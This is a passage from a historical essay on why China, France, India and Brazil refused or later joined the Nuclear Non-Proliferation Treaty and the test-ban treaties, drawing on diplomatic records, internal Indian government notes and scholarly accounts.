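China attacked the NPT far more harshly than France did. The day after the General Assembly endorsed the treaty, a commentator in *People's Daily* called it "thoroughly unequal" and more outrageous than the partial test ban. *Peking Review* (1968), a Chinese weekly for foreign readers, translated the commentary. The commentator argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could go on making nuclear weapons and had not promised not to use them against states without them, while those states would lose the right to develop such weapons in self-defence. The commentator also argued that states accepting the "nuclear protection" on offer would become protectorates, and that protection for India would help to encircle China.

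The commentator did not mention that the treaty would put China on the privileged side.

In those years the Chinese government welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons, at least in words. Chen Yi told reporters in September 1965 that he hoped African and Asian countries would make atom bombs themselves and that it would be better if more countries had them. But he said it was "not realistic" to ask China to help make them, in remarks published as *Vice-Premier Chen Yi Answers Questions Put by Correspondents* (1966). *China and Nuclear Proliferation* (1966), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised the Chinese reasoning as being that total nuclear disarmament would come only after several more countries had the bomb. China also had less to fear from new nuclear powers than the Soviet Union did. *Chinese Views on the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), in *The China Quarterly*, observed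 that none of the likely candidates posed as immediate a challenge to China as China did to the Soviet Union.

China took the UN seat from Taiwan's government in 1971 and joined the IAEA in 1984, after the United States, Britain and France had linked nuclear trade to membership. It joined the NPT in March 1992, five months before France. *People's Daily* had earlier denounced the treaty, but three years after joining, China's diplomats sought support from non-aligned states for extending it indefinitely.

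The CTBT negotiations ran in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. France had paused its tests for nearly four years, but it carried out a final six between September 1995 and January 1996. The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last* reported that the French delegate, Errera, accepted a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small, although the British, Russian and American militaries still wanted low-yield tests. France ratified the CTBT in April 1998.

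China held its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, immediately after the United States. When the Chinese Foreign Ministry wrote *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 52 countries had ratified the treaty, but China had not yet done so.

### Why they changed course

The end of their test programmes explains fairly well when the two countries signed the CTBT. Zhou's complaint that the Americans gave up open-air tests only once they no longer needed them applies equally to France in 1996. It fits China less well, since China stopped after 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000) reports that China's military scientists had deep reservations about the treaty because it would constrain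 the modernisation of the arsenal. The end of testing cannot explain why either country joined the NPT, which does not restrict tests by nuclear-weapon states.

The NPT required little of China and France because it recognised them as nuclear-weapon states. This was equally true in 1968, when both refused to join, so their status alone cannot explain the change either.

Taking part in the negotiations may have influenced China's decision to sign the CTBT. China was involved throughout, and the treaty bans the same explosions for every party, including underground ones, which answered part of China's original complaint. But in November 1964 *People's Daily* had ruled out joining even a ban that covered underground tests, so China's position had also changed. Participation does little to explain why China and France joined the NPT, because others had written the text and nobody reopened it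 for them.

The evidence of outside pressure is more direct, at least for China. Gill and Medeiros describe China's accession to the NPT as part of a diplomatic effort to repair its image after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Mitterrand's announcement had also left China as the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the treaty.

China faced more specific pressure over testing. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the test site. From January 1996 China was the only country still testing. After China signed the CTBT, Japan opened talks on a loan package of about $5.3 billion. But China had kept testing for more than a year after Japan first cut aid, so the pressure did not stop it from finishing a last series of tests.

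It is harder to show that China and France joined because they had become more interested in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. France had already called the spread of these weapons undesirable in 1968. China limited its nuclear exports after joining the NPT, but more as a concession to the United States than out of a new conviction. After joining, it sold ring magnets to a Pakistani nuclear plant that was not under safeguards. In May 1996, facing the threat of American sanctions, it promised not to help such plants again. It also curbed its nuclear trade with Iran, partly because the Clinton administration offered to put a dormant nuclear co-operation agreement into effect.

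The most likely explanation for why China and France joined the NPT is that membership had always had few disadvantages for them, and by 1992 staying outside had begun to have more.

### What China kept and what it dropped

Qin, China's UN ambassador, circulated the government's statement on its last nuclear test in his *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (1996). Sun, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, gave the *Statement by Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2023) at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 NPT review conference. The table compares both texts with China's proposals of 1963 and 1964.

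| Subject | 1963–64 | 1996 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Total prohibition and destruction | The same | The same |
| First use | China promises in October 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first | Repeats the promise and asks other nuclear-weapon states to make it | Repeats the promise and proposes a treaty among nuclear-weapon states |
| Forces abroad | Dismantle all foreign military bases | Bring nuclear weapons home | Bring nuclear weapons home |
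| Nuclear-free zones | Create new ones, including one that covers the United States, the Soviet Union and China | Support and respect such zones | Ratify the protocols to existing zone treaties |
| Order of disarmament | All countries renounce nuclear weapons together | States with huge arsenals make drastic cuts | Step by step, with the largest arsenals first |
| Forum | A summit of all heads of government | A convention negotiated by all states | Existing bodies and talks among governments |

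China kept its calls for total prohibition and no first use, the proposals that constrained it least. It could keep its weapons until everyone else agreed to give theirs up, and a promise not to use them first does not limit how many it has. It dropped the proposed zone that would have disarmed it along with its rivals.

The Chinese government still made the monopoly charge on the day of its first nuclear test, but it had dropped the charge by 1996. That year it wrote that "historical circumstances" had compelled China to develop nuclear weapons, and it cited foreign aggression and nuclear threats without using the word "monopoly". It also called China a "nuclear-weapon State", the NPT's own term for the states with special status under the treaty.

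By 2023 Sun was defending the NPT's authority and accusing the United States, Britain and Australia of undermining it with their AUKUS submarine agreement. He also argued that countries with very different arsenals should not have to meet the same disarmament and transparency obligations. This was partly consistent with China's objection in 1968 to rules that favoured the strongest states, because Sun wanted those states to do more. But under his argument, China would not have to make cuts while the United States and Russia have far more weapons.

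### The vote of June 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the Security Council, including China and France, unanimously adopted Resolution 1172. The Council condemned the tests, demanded that the two countries conduct no more, and called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons. It urged them to join the NPT and the CTBT without conditions, and recalled that under the NPT neither could be a nuclear-weapon state. India's foreign ministry called the resolution "coercive and unhelpful".

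China had stopped testing and had signed a treaty that set the same rule for everyone, so it could defend the demand that India and Pakistan stop too. That defence did not cover the demand that they give up their nuclear weapons programmes, because China was keeping its own. The Council was asking India and Pakistan to accept the position that China had refused to accept in the 1960s.

The vote shows that China no longer held the view Chen Yi had expressed in 1965, that the world would be better off if more countries had the bomb. Hostility to India cannot fully explain the vote, because the resolution also condemned Pakistan, China's friend.

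The vote is much weaker evidence about what Chinese leaders believed in 1963. Zhou and Chen had both died in the 1970s, and their successors governed a country with an arsenal, a permanent seat on the Council and two nuclear-armed neighbours to the south. Zhou and Chen had also made their case in private, and a vote thirty-five years later does not show that they were pretending. It does suggest that China had objected most to its own exclusion, since it did not object to the same division once it was among the states allowed nuclear weapons.

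## India in the NPT negotiations and the 1974 explosion

India, like China and France, stayed out of the NPT. The treaty would have let China and France keep their nuclear weapons, but India would have had to promise never to acquire any. India also had a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour in China and no nuclear-armed ally.

India had a seat in the negotiations, which China had lacked in 1963. It was one of the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, and its diplomats tried for about three years to change the treaty before the government refused to sign it.

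### Five principles for a treaty

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, proposed an end to nuclear testing in 1954 (Weiss, *India and the NPT*, 2010), and India signed the partial test ban in 1963. On 10 October 1964, six days before China's first test, India's representative at the United Nations asked the General Assembly to take up the "non-proliferation of nuclear weapons". The Indian analyst A. Vinod Kumar describes the request in *NPT@50*, written for IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi.

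China's bomb did not change India's official position. In May 1966, after China's third test, Foreign Minister Swaran Singh told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that supporting nuclear disarmament would serve India's security better than building weapons (Parliament of India, 1966).

By then the United States and the Soviet Union had each drafted a treaty. Shaker's history of the negotiations (2016) dates the American draft to 17 August 1965 and the Soviet one to 24 September. Neither government wanted the treaty to limit its own arsenal. V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, had already compared such a treaty to the decree of a seventeenth-century Indian emperor who banned drinking though he was a drunkard himself.

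The non-aligned members of the committee proposed five principles instead, and on 19 November 1965 the General Assembly adopted them in Resolution 2028. A treaty should:

1. leave no loopholes through which any state, nuclear or non-nuclear, could proliferate;
2. contain an acceptable balance of responsibilities and obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers;
3. be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular;
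4. include workable provisions to make it effective;
5. leave groups of states free to agree on regional zones without nuclear weapons.

India relied most on the second principle. It took "balance" to mean that the nuclear powers must stop making nuclear weapons, but this requirement was not in the text, so the two superpowers could accept the principle without accepting India's reading. In March 1967 the Indian government said it would sign a treaty that met the UN's principles, but that it should not be "discriminatory" or unequal (Parliament of India, 1967).

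Other non-aligned governments were also deciding how much to insist on. In *Non-Aligned Meeting*, Trivedi (1967) reported to his government on a private meeting the group held on 7 June. The Brazilian delegate said the group could not hope for an exact balance, and asked whether its members were ready to sign a treaty that placed no obligations on the nuclear powers.

Later that month Trivedi tried to clear up what he called misunderstandings of the non-aligned case, as recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967). He said the non-aligned states wanted a balanced treaty, not compensation for giving up the bomb, because only a balanced treaty would stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also denied that India was asking for disarmament in the treaty. He called a halt in production "non-armament" because it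 would leave every existing weapon in place. Refusing a discriminatory treaty did not mean that India wanted a bomb, he said, and its policy had not changed even though China had just exploded a thermonuclear device.

### What Trivedi asked for

Trivedi answered the superpowers' identical drafts of 24 August 1967 in a long speech on 28 September, printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967).

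He first argued that new states acquire nuclear weapons because the existing nuclear powers keep making them, so a treaty that stops only the newcomers leaves the cause in place. British and French delegates had made a similar argument in the 1950s, warning that other countries would build the bomb unless production stopped everywhere. France and China had since built it.

This history is weaker evidence than Trivedi claimed. China wanted a bomb after American threats in the 1950s, and the United States would still have had ample means to repeat those threats if it had halted production. The record after 1968 also counts against his argument, because the superpowers' arsenals kept growing into the 1980s, yet very few of the states that had renounced nuclear weapons built any.

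Trivedi's argument about fairness does not depend on that claim. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed, as a principle for all disarmament talks, that no measure should give any state a military advantage and that security should be "ensured equally for all". Trivedi said this had to include states close to hostile nuclear arsenals as well as those far away, and non-aligned states as well as members of alliances. A treaty that let five states enlarge their arsenals and forbade everyone else to start one did not meet that standard. The draft offered only good intentions on disarmament in its preamble, and he said there was no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".

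In his version of the central clause, every party would undertake not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons from then on. The table compares his main proposals with the treaty that opened for signature nine months later.

| Subject | Trivedi's proposal, September 1967 | Treaty of 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear weapons | Every party stops | Only non-nuclear-weapon states must not make them |
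| Helping others make them | Forbidden, even between nuclear powers | Forbidden only where the recipient has no nuclear weapons |
| Peaceful nuclear explosives | Left out of the treaty | Forbidden to non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Inspections | The same for every party | Required only of non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Disarmament | At least an article stating the nuclear powers' resolve | An article committing all parties to negotiate in good faith |

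Disarmament was the only issue on which Trivedi got something close to what he asked for. He had said that a specific disarmament programme would be ideal but that the nuclear powers were not prepared to consider one. He therefore suggested an article that would affirm their "solemn resolve" and be linked to the treaty's review conference. Sweden and Mexico had already made proposals for filling the gaps in the draft, so India cannot take sole credit for Article VI.

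Although he complained about discrimination, he was flexible about inspections. He thought it was enough to inspect the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, since mines and reactors alone could not produce a weapon, but India would accept any wider system that applied to everyone. Either system would have opened India's own plutonium plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to inspectors. The offer carried little risk, however, because the Soviet Union refused to allow any inspection of its facilities.

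Trivedi objected to unequal obligations and did not ask for equal possession. He acknowledged that his treaty would only freeze the nuclear threat at its existing level. A production halt would have answered much of his complaint without any of the five powers giving up the bombs they had.

China posed a harder problem because it had declared that it would sign no such treaty. Trivedi quoted a Chinese statement that nuclear weapons in more hands would encourage "revolutionary peoples", and used it to argue for inspections that could catch a nuclear power passing weapons to a friend. But if the Americans and Soviets had accepted the balanced obligations Trivedi wanted, they would have stopped making weapons while China, outside the treaty, continued. India might then have been less secure than under an unbalanced treaty.

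### Peaceful explosions and "atomic apartheid"

The superpowers' earlier drafts covered only nuclear weapons. The August draft added the ban on "other nuclear explosive devices", and American officials proposed that the nuclear powers carry out peaceful explosions for other countries on commercial terms.

Trivedi wanted every reference to these devices removed. He said India favoured the spread of nuclear technology for peaceful purposes as strongly as it opposed the spread of weapons, and he accused the nuclear powers of seeking a "super-commercial monopoly". He offered, as a condition, a universal system of safeguards to ensure that no country made weapons while researching peaceful explosives.

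According to Vinod Kumar, Indian delegates also called the commercial proposals "atomic apartheid". This appears to be India's first use of the word "apartheid" for nuclear rules. The word referred to civil technology then, but to the weapons themselves in 1998.

Vinod Kumar attributes this phrase and another, "atomic commercial super-monopoly", to M. A. Husain, at the committee's meetings of 23 May 1967 and 27 February 1968. The United Nations' *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), an index of the debates, confirms that India spoke on both days but does not name the speakers. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting* (1968) shows that Husain represented India in March 1968. But the speaker in May 1967 was probably Trivedi, who represented India in June and September of that year and used nearly the same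 words about a commercial monopoly.

The charge was popular in Parliament. In a debate on 31 May 1967, a speaker said that the powers with a monopoly of nuclear weapons now wanted to stop others from experimenting even for peaceful purposes. The speaker argued that countries would have to turn to atomic energy as coal and water power ran short (Parliament of India, 1967). In July another speaker complained that the treaty's cut-off date put China among the "privileged" nations. This speaker called the monopoly of weapons "bad enough" and said a monopoly of research was worse for a country as advanced as India (Parliament of India, 1967).

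The treaty distinguished nuclear explosives from other civil uses of nuclear energy, but these speakers did not. Explosives were the only civil use it banned, and they have nothing to do with replacing coal-fired power stations. The wider fear had some basis, since inspections could burden civil industry and suppliers could use them as a reason to withhold equipment. But when Trivedi objected to the words "other nuclear explosive devices", he was objecting to losing the right to make a device that could serve as a bomb.

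India looked for precedents in the Latin American treaty of February 1967, which made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone and had a clause on peaceful explosions. In a telegram that month, held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Trivedi described discussing the treaty with the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles. Nicaragua had signed with a statement that it understood the treaty to allow nuclear explosions for building canals, and Trivedi argued that the other signatories had in effect accepted this. García Robles answered that the treaty did not permit reservations. Brazil, which read the treaty as Trivedi did, was the only country to back India on this point in Geneva.

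India also had a domestic reason to care about the superpowers' new wording. After China's first test, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, argued publicly for a nuclear deterrent. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed nuclear weapons. By Weiss's account, Bhabha then proposed as a compromise that India develop the capacity for a "peaceful nuclear explosive", and Shastri gave in. The new wording would have forbidden what Bhabha proposed.

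### The search for protection

India could have become safer without a bomb if a nuclear power had promised to defend it. In April 1967 L. K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, visited the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain to seek security assurances. The three governments preferred to offer assurances through the UN Security Council, and only to states that signed the treaty.

Trivedi was guarded in public that September. He said assurances were "not the same thing as security" and should come only after the treaty had stopped the nuclear powers from adding to the threat.

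The Security Council adopted the promise as Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968. Husain (1968) had reviewed the draft two months earlier in *NPT and Security Assurances*, a top-secret note for the prime minister, and found that it offered little. The three powers declared an intention to help a victim of nuclear attack or threat, but did not bind themselves to do so. They would act through the Council, where a veto could block them. Until the Council acted, states could use their existing right of collective self-defence, but the three powers offered nothing beyond what their alliances already required. They also made no promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons against states that had none. Husain concluded that they had kept "absolute freedom" to decide whether an attack had taken place and what to do about it.

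In the draft's favor, he added that the three governments probably could not go further within the political limits of the day, and he saw some validity in their claim that even a declaration that they would act before the Council did was a significant commitment.

India was one of 21 states that abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968, a week before the Council acted. Its delegates said that the treaty did not conform to Resolution 2028, lacked balanced obligations and universal safeguards, and restricted peaceful explosions only for states without nuclear weapons. It also set no time limit for ending vertical proliferation. They called the disarmament article an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

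### What officials wrote in April 1968

The Indian government had settled on these arguments in private that April. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, Shastri's successor, spoke about the treaty in Parliament on 5 April, according to the Permanent Mission of India in Geneva. She said that India would be driven by its "self-enlightenment". Six days later Husain, the ambassador to Switzerland, wrote his note so that ministers could decide what the delegation in New York should say.

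He examined how well India's four public objections to the treaty held up. India argued that the treaty did not stop vertical proliferation, had no purposeful link with disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on states without nuclear weapons.

Husain wrote that India read the UN's resolutions as requiring an end to the production of weapons, but most countries did not. They saw the treaty as a measure against the spread of weapons to new states, so India was in effect describing a different treaty. Even Romania and Brazil, the treaty's most ardent opponents, had not proposed an amendment to stop vertical proliferation. India could go on using the argument to justify its refusal, he wrote, but should be aware that its posture was "purely tactical".

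He also reported that the superpowers had privately told India they had to keep their lead over China for as long as China kept developing nuclear weapons and threatening India and others. If Indian officials accepted this, the continued production they denounced in public was partly in India's interest.

Husain thought the objection about peaceful explosions was no better. He called India's attempted distinction between peaceful and military devices "scientifically untenable". Britain and the United States had offered to open their civil plants to inspection, subject to national security. Husain thought the offer largely illusory because they could hide anything under a weapons programme, but he suggested mentioning this only in passing, since pressing the point would only embarrass the Soviet Union.

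Only the argument about disarmament remained. Husain thought detailed disarmament measures did not belong in the treaty, but that it was "entirely justifiable" to press the nuclear powers to act early. Other governments were likely to propose a review every five years, a right to withdraw if disarmament stalled, or a treaty limited to twenty years. These changes would improve the treaty, and India could hardly oppose them after all it had said. He proposed that India welcome them but say they did not go far enough.

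The rest of his advice concerned how to refuse without harming India's interests. The delegation should not canvass support or propose amendments, because that would imply a commitment to sign if the effort succeeded. It should avoid bitterness towards the superpowers and pointed references to France, which would be outside the treaty and might one day help India's nuclear programme. Above all, it should not overplay the threat from China. Otherwise the nuclear powers might think China was India's real reason for refusing and try to overcome the refusal by offering better assurances. Alarm about China could also strengthen the demand at home to change "the national policy of not building the bomb".

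Husain (1968), in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers*, reported to the head of the civil service that a committee of senior civil servants had accepted most of this. The committee wanted the Chinese threat neither overplayed nor underplayed, and no mention of Pakistan. It also said that India generally favoured a separate treaty allowing states without nuclear weapons to carry out peaceful explosions themselves, under international safeguards.

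P. N. Haksar, now the prime minister's secretary, turned the advice into draft instructions dated 20 April. *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar 1968) put much more weight on principle. Haksar wrote that India should judge the treaty by its own interests, and cited as a precedent its refusal to sign the peace treaty with Japan after the Second World War because that treaty was "unequal and discriminatory". He argued that the NPT would add another division to a world already split by ideology, alliances and wealth. Signing would suggest progress where there was none, and staying out would be a symbolic protest.

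Haksar also said that India's position was not simply a matter of keeping its "so-called options open", as some suspected. He said India had "as much right to possess nuclear weapons as anybody else", but that possessing them was neither necessary nor desirable. He then described China as a hostile neighbour that accepted no norms of international behaviour and would not be bound by the treaty.

Haksar's voting instructions nevertheless followed Husain's plan. Delegates were to vote for any improvement on disarmament that gathered support and then explain that it fell short. Haksar added in brackets that it was "safe to predict" that such proposals would fall short. The delegates were to especially emphasize vertical proliferation, the argument Husain had called tactical. Haksar had them abstain on the paragraph that tied security assurances to the treaty, although the civil servants had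 wanted them to vote against it.

### Why India refused

The papers show that by April 1968 India was using the monopoly charge to justify a decision it had already made. A government that was bargaining would have stated its terms and looked for allies, but India told its delegates to do neither.

Vinod Kumar goes further, arguing that India had decided to refuse before the superpowers' joint draft reached the committee, and that it used idealism to cover the pursuit of national interests. The April papers do not support the first claim. Husain referred to a decision that might "continue to remain firm", so India had made it before 11 April, but the committee had had the identical drafts since the previous August. India may have decided after seeing that the superpowers would not accept a production halt. In that case, the inequality could have been part of the reason it refused, and the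 cynical tone of the 1968 papers would come from officials managing an argument they had already lost.

The decision was also not quite final. Husain asked the Department of Atomic Energy to consider what changes India would want if it had to sign "at some future uncertain date". He ended by saying the whole approach would have to be different if the government chose to sign, with or without changes on disarmament and peaceful uses.

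Scholars have proposed several reasons for the decision itself. Andrew Kennedy, a political scientist, stressed security in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* (2011). He argued that India could do without a bomb while its leaders believed that the superpowers would protect it from China and that disarmament diplomacy might work, and that it moved towards one as those hopes faded. Jha's tour and Haksar's passage on China fit this account well. Husain's advice fits less well, since a government that wanted protection above all would have played up the threat to get a better promise. He may have thought that no promise would be good enough. His criticism of the draft was sound, and he wanted to avoid strong words against it in case India one day needed the help.

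In *Ascending Order* (2022), Rohan Mukherjee argues that rising powers want recognition as equals of the great powers, and that they co-operate with institutions that are open to them and follow fair procedures. India's behaviour before 1968 fits his argument, since it signed the partial test ban, which had the same rules for everyone, but refused the NPT, whose rules were unequal. Haksar's reference to the Japanese treaty is also unlikely to have been a show for foreigners, because he made it in a secret paper for his own prime minister. But unequal treatment may not fully explain why India accepted one treaty and refused the other, because the NPT also restricted India more. The test ban left India free to make nuclear explosives and test them underground, which the NPT would have prohibited.

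Some writers think India wanted to keep the option of building weapons, and Weiss traces this aim back well before the treaty. Nehru said in 1948 that India would develop atomic energy for peace but that no "pious sentiments" would stop it from using it otherwise if compelled. At the 1956 conference on the IAEA's statute, Bhabha opposed strict control of plutonium and warned of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". In 1960 he told Nehru that he could build a bomb in about a year, and Nehru told him not to until instructed. Weiss thinks India's position was probably fixed once it became clear that the treaty's 1967 cut-off would recognize China as a nuclear-weapon state and exclude India.

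The dispute over peaceful explosions is the best evidence for this view. Husain knew that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear device from a weapon, but India kept demanding the right to build one, and the civil servants who read his note still favoured a treaty that would allow it. A government interested mainly in cheap canals and gas wells could have accepted the superpowers' offer to carry out the explosions, or backed Sweden's proposal to put them under international control. Husain was willing to back Sweden's proposal, but Haksar told the delegates to ask for instructions first.

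This does not mean that India had decided to build an arsenal. Haksar and Husain both wrote in secret that its policy was not to have nuclear weapons, and they had no reason to mislead the prime minister. India could keep the option of building them while hoping never to use it. China's bomb made the option valuable, and giving it up was harder to defend at home because China would have a legal privilege denied to India.

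The equal treaty that Trivedi proposed does not help distinguish these motives either. It would have stopped the nuclear powers from making more weapons while leaving India free to make nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. India could have signed it out of a belief in equality and still kept most of its option to build nuclear weapons.

### The explosion of 1974

India exploded a nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said India was not developing nuclear weapons.

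The explosion did not violate the partial test ban, because it was underground, or the NPT, because India had not joined. But the word "peaceful" mattered legally. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Weiss notes that the Americans had required India to use the heavy water for peaceful purposes but had attached no safeguards to it. If the device was a weapon, India had broken that requirement.

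India's claim that the explosion was peaceful was less strange than it sounds now, because American and Soviet scientists had carried out nuclear explosions for civil purposes and the NPT itself promised to share the benefits. The Rajya Sabha's *Nuclear Explosion by Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), a debate in the upper house that August, lists uses for underground blasts, including releasing natural gas and oil that ordinary wells could not reach. It also includes the argument that the government had "no right to deny nuclear defence of the country", since even Vinoba Bhave, a well-known follower of Gandhi, was said to feel that the explosion could help keep the peace in the region. It could do so only if neighbouring countries took it for a bomb.

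India's later conduct also counts against the civil explanation. No programme of nuclear mining or canal building followed, and when India next exploded nuclear devices, in May 1998, it called them weapons. But India waited twenty-four years to test again after showing that it could make a bomb, which counts equally against the view that it refused the NPT in order to arm itself at once.

Foreign governments mostly judged the device by what it could do, and exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. In September 1974 Trivedi, by then a secretary in the foreign ministry, presented a paper on India's approach to nuclear energy and non-proliferation at a meeting in Divonne, France. Seven years earlier he had asked the disarmament committee to leave "explosive devices for peaceful purposes" out of the treaty. The committee's text did not exempt them, so if India had signed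 it, the explosion would have violated the treaty whatever the government called the device.

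## Brazil and the "freezing of world power"

Brazil, like India, was one of the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee, and it made nearly the same complaints about the NPT. It abstained in the General Assembly vote of June 1968, refused to sign, and later ran nuclear plants that no foreign inspector could enter. But Brazil never built a bomb. It joined the treaty in September 1998, four months after India's tests, on the same terms it had rejected thirty years earlier.

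### Castro's two dates

The phrase "freezing of world power" comes from J. A. de Araújo Castro, a former foreign minister who represented Brazil at the United Nations from 1968 to 1971. He argued in *El Continente Americano dentro de la Problemática Mundial*, an article based on a lecture he gave in Washington in December 1970, that the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to fix the distribution of power at two arbitrary dates. The first was 24 October 1945, when the UN Charter took effect and gave five states permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council. The second was 1 January 1967, the NPT's cut-off for nuclear-weapon states. The Charter and the NPT each turned the balance of power at one moment into a legal rank that a country could not later earn by growing stronger. The five permanent members could also protect their rank, because amending the Charter required the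 consent of all five.

Castro said the NPT divided countries into strong and weak and treated only the strong as adult and responsible. He thought all of history contradicted the treaty's assumption that power brings prudence. The nuclear powers gave up only the right to help others get the bomb, and none of them seemed keen to do that anyway. He thought France and China might gain most from the treaty even if they never signed it, because it kept the bomb from West Germany and Japan.

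Castro's biographer, Vargas, concludes in *Um mundo que também é nosso* (2013) that Castro was concerned mainly with the attempt to make an imbalance of power permanent in law, rather than with security itself. Indian officials shared his objection to unequal rules, but they also had to ask how India would protect itself from China if it renounced the bomb. Brazil had no nuclear-armed neighbour. A firm promise of protection might have met part of India's complaint but none of Castro's, because accepting a protector would have meant accepting a lower rank.

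Castro applied the same idea beyond nuclear weapons. He suspected that international campaigns for population control and against pollution would also keep poor countries where they were, since the rich ones had industrialised without such limits. Vargas reports that the economist Roberto Campos called the theory an invitation to a conspiratorial reading of history. That is a little unfair, because Castro never doubted that the superpowers were rivals, but thought they could still share an interest in keeping others out. His comparison with the Charter was flawed, though, because the NPT, unlike the Charter, was not yet permanent.

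In August 1968 Castro, who disliked the treaty, suggested that Brazil and other dissatisfied states pass General Assembly resolutions setting specific duties for the nuclear powers, so that the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states would gradually become more equal. The resolutions could carry only moral sanctions, but he thought the superpowers would find them hard to oppose. India's delegates, by contrast, had orders that spring not to propose amendments.

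Araujo Castro's argument reached soldiers as well as diplomats. *The United Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure* (1972) is adapted from a speech he gave to Brazil's National War College the year before. According to Vargas, Brazilian diplomats kept using the argument, basically unchanged, for three decades.

### The claim to peaceful explosions

In Geneva, Brazil's delegate, Azeredo da Silveira, concentrated on the right to make peaceful nuclear explosives. The United States had offered a substitute in March 1967, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1967). Countries could apply through an international body for a nuclear explosion service, an early version of the one Article V of the NPT later promised.

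Silveira rejected this arrangement on 4 July, in a speech printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Tenth Meeting* (1967). He argued that a country that gave up making explosives would also lose the industrial techniques that came with the research, and would depend on the goodwill of the nuclear powers, which could change with their alliances and interests. He called the result "an irreversible status of inferiority and dependence".

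Silveira said Brazil might give up peaceful explosives only if every nation stopped making nuclear explosives of any kind and a single international organisation took over their manufacture. The nuclear powers were never going to agree to that. He also asked whether having nuclear weapons made a country more responsible. If it did, he said, that would be "a very good reason to go nuclear". This argument is hard to answer for anyone who defends the treaty on the ground that the five nuclear powers can be trusted.

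His technical argument was weaker. He wanted states to promise not to make weapons and inspectors to verify this. Under that arrangement, a peaceful explosive would not violate the treaty. But if the device is itself a usable bomb, inspectors can do little more than watch it and hope to notice if the owner decides to use it as a weapon. A document of 7 November 1967 in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1967) describes an argument over this point. Silveira said scientists in developing countries would learn the technology anyway, so governments should regulate it instead of denying it to them. The Mexican delegate, Castañeda, replied that no controls could prevent the misuse of a canister that was for all practical purposes a bomb.

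Latin American governments had faced the same difficulty when drafting the Treaty of Tlatelolco, their nuclear-free-zone treaty of February 1967. An early draft defined a nuclear weapon partly by its intended use. García Robles of Mexico explained to Trivedi and other delegates that month that the drafters had come to doubt this test because a country could own a hundred devices and say it did not intend them for war. The final text covers any device with "a group of characteristics" suited to war, whatever its owner intends. Yet Article 18 allows peaceful explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons, if they comply with the rest of the treaty, including that definition.

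Mexico concluded that nobody could carry out such an explosion until scientists could build a device that was clearly not a weapon. Brazil signed on 9 May 1967 with the opposite understanding, that Article 18 let it carry out such explosions by its own means. In a statement that day, its foreign minister stressed Brazil's peaceful intentions and its determination to promote nuclear energy (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Telegram Indian Embassy Brazil*, 1967).

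Each side could point to words in Article 18, and García Robles had admitted that the compromise left some room for different interpretations. He told the Geneva committee that the International Court of Justice could settle any dispute, but nobody took the question there. Brazil ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1968 without waiving the treaty's strict conditions for entry into force, so it did not bind Brazil until 1994.

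Brazil's military government discussed its terms in private. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes Fortieth Session Brazilian National Security Council*, the head of the president's military staff introduces the only agenda item, proposals for a national nuclear policy. According to the archive's summary, the council made the right to peaceful explosions a condition of joining the NPT. Several ministers also defended the possible future use of nuclear energy for reasons of international security, so their interest went beyond civil projects such as digging canals.

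### A secret programme and Argentine inspectors

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from used fuel. Silveira was foreign minister by then. The imported plants would be under IAEA safeguards, but the American government tried to stop the sale of the enrichment and plutonium technology. The programme was slow and expensive, and by 2001 Brazil had finished only one of the reactors.

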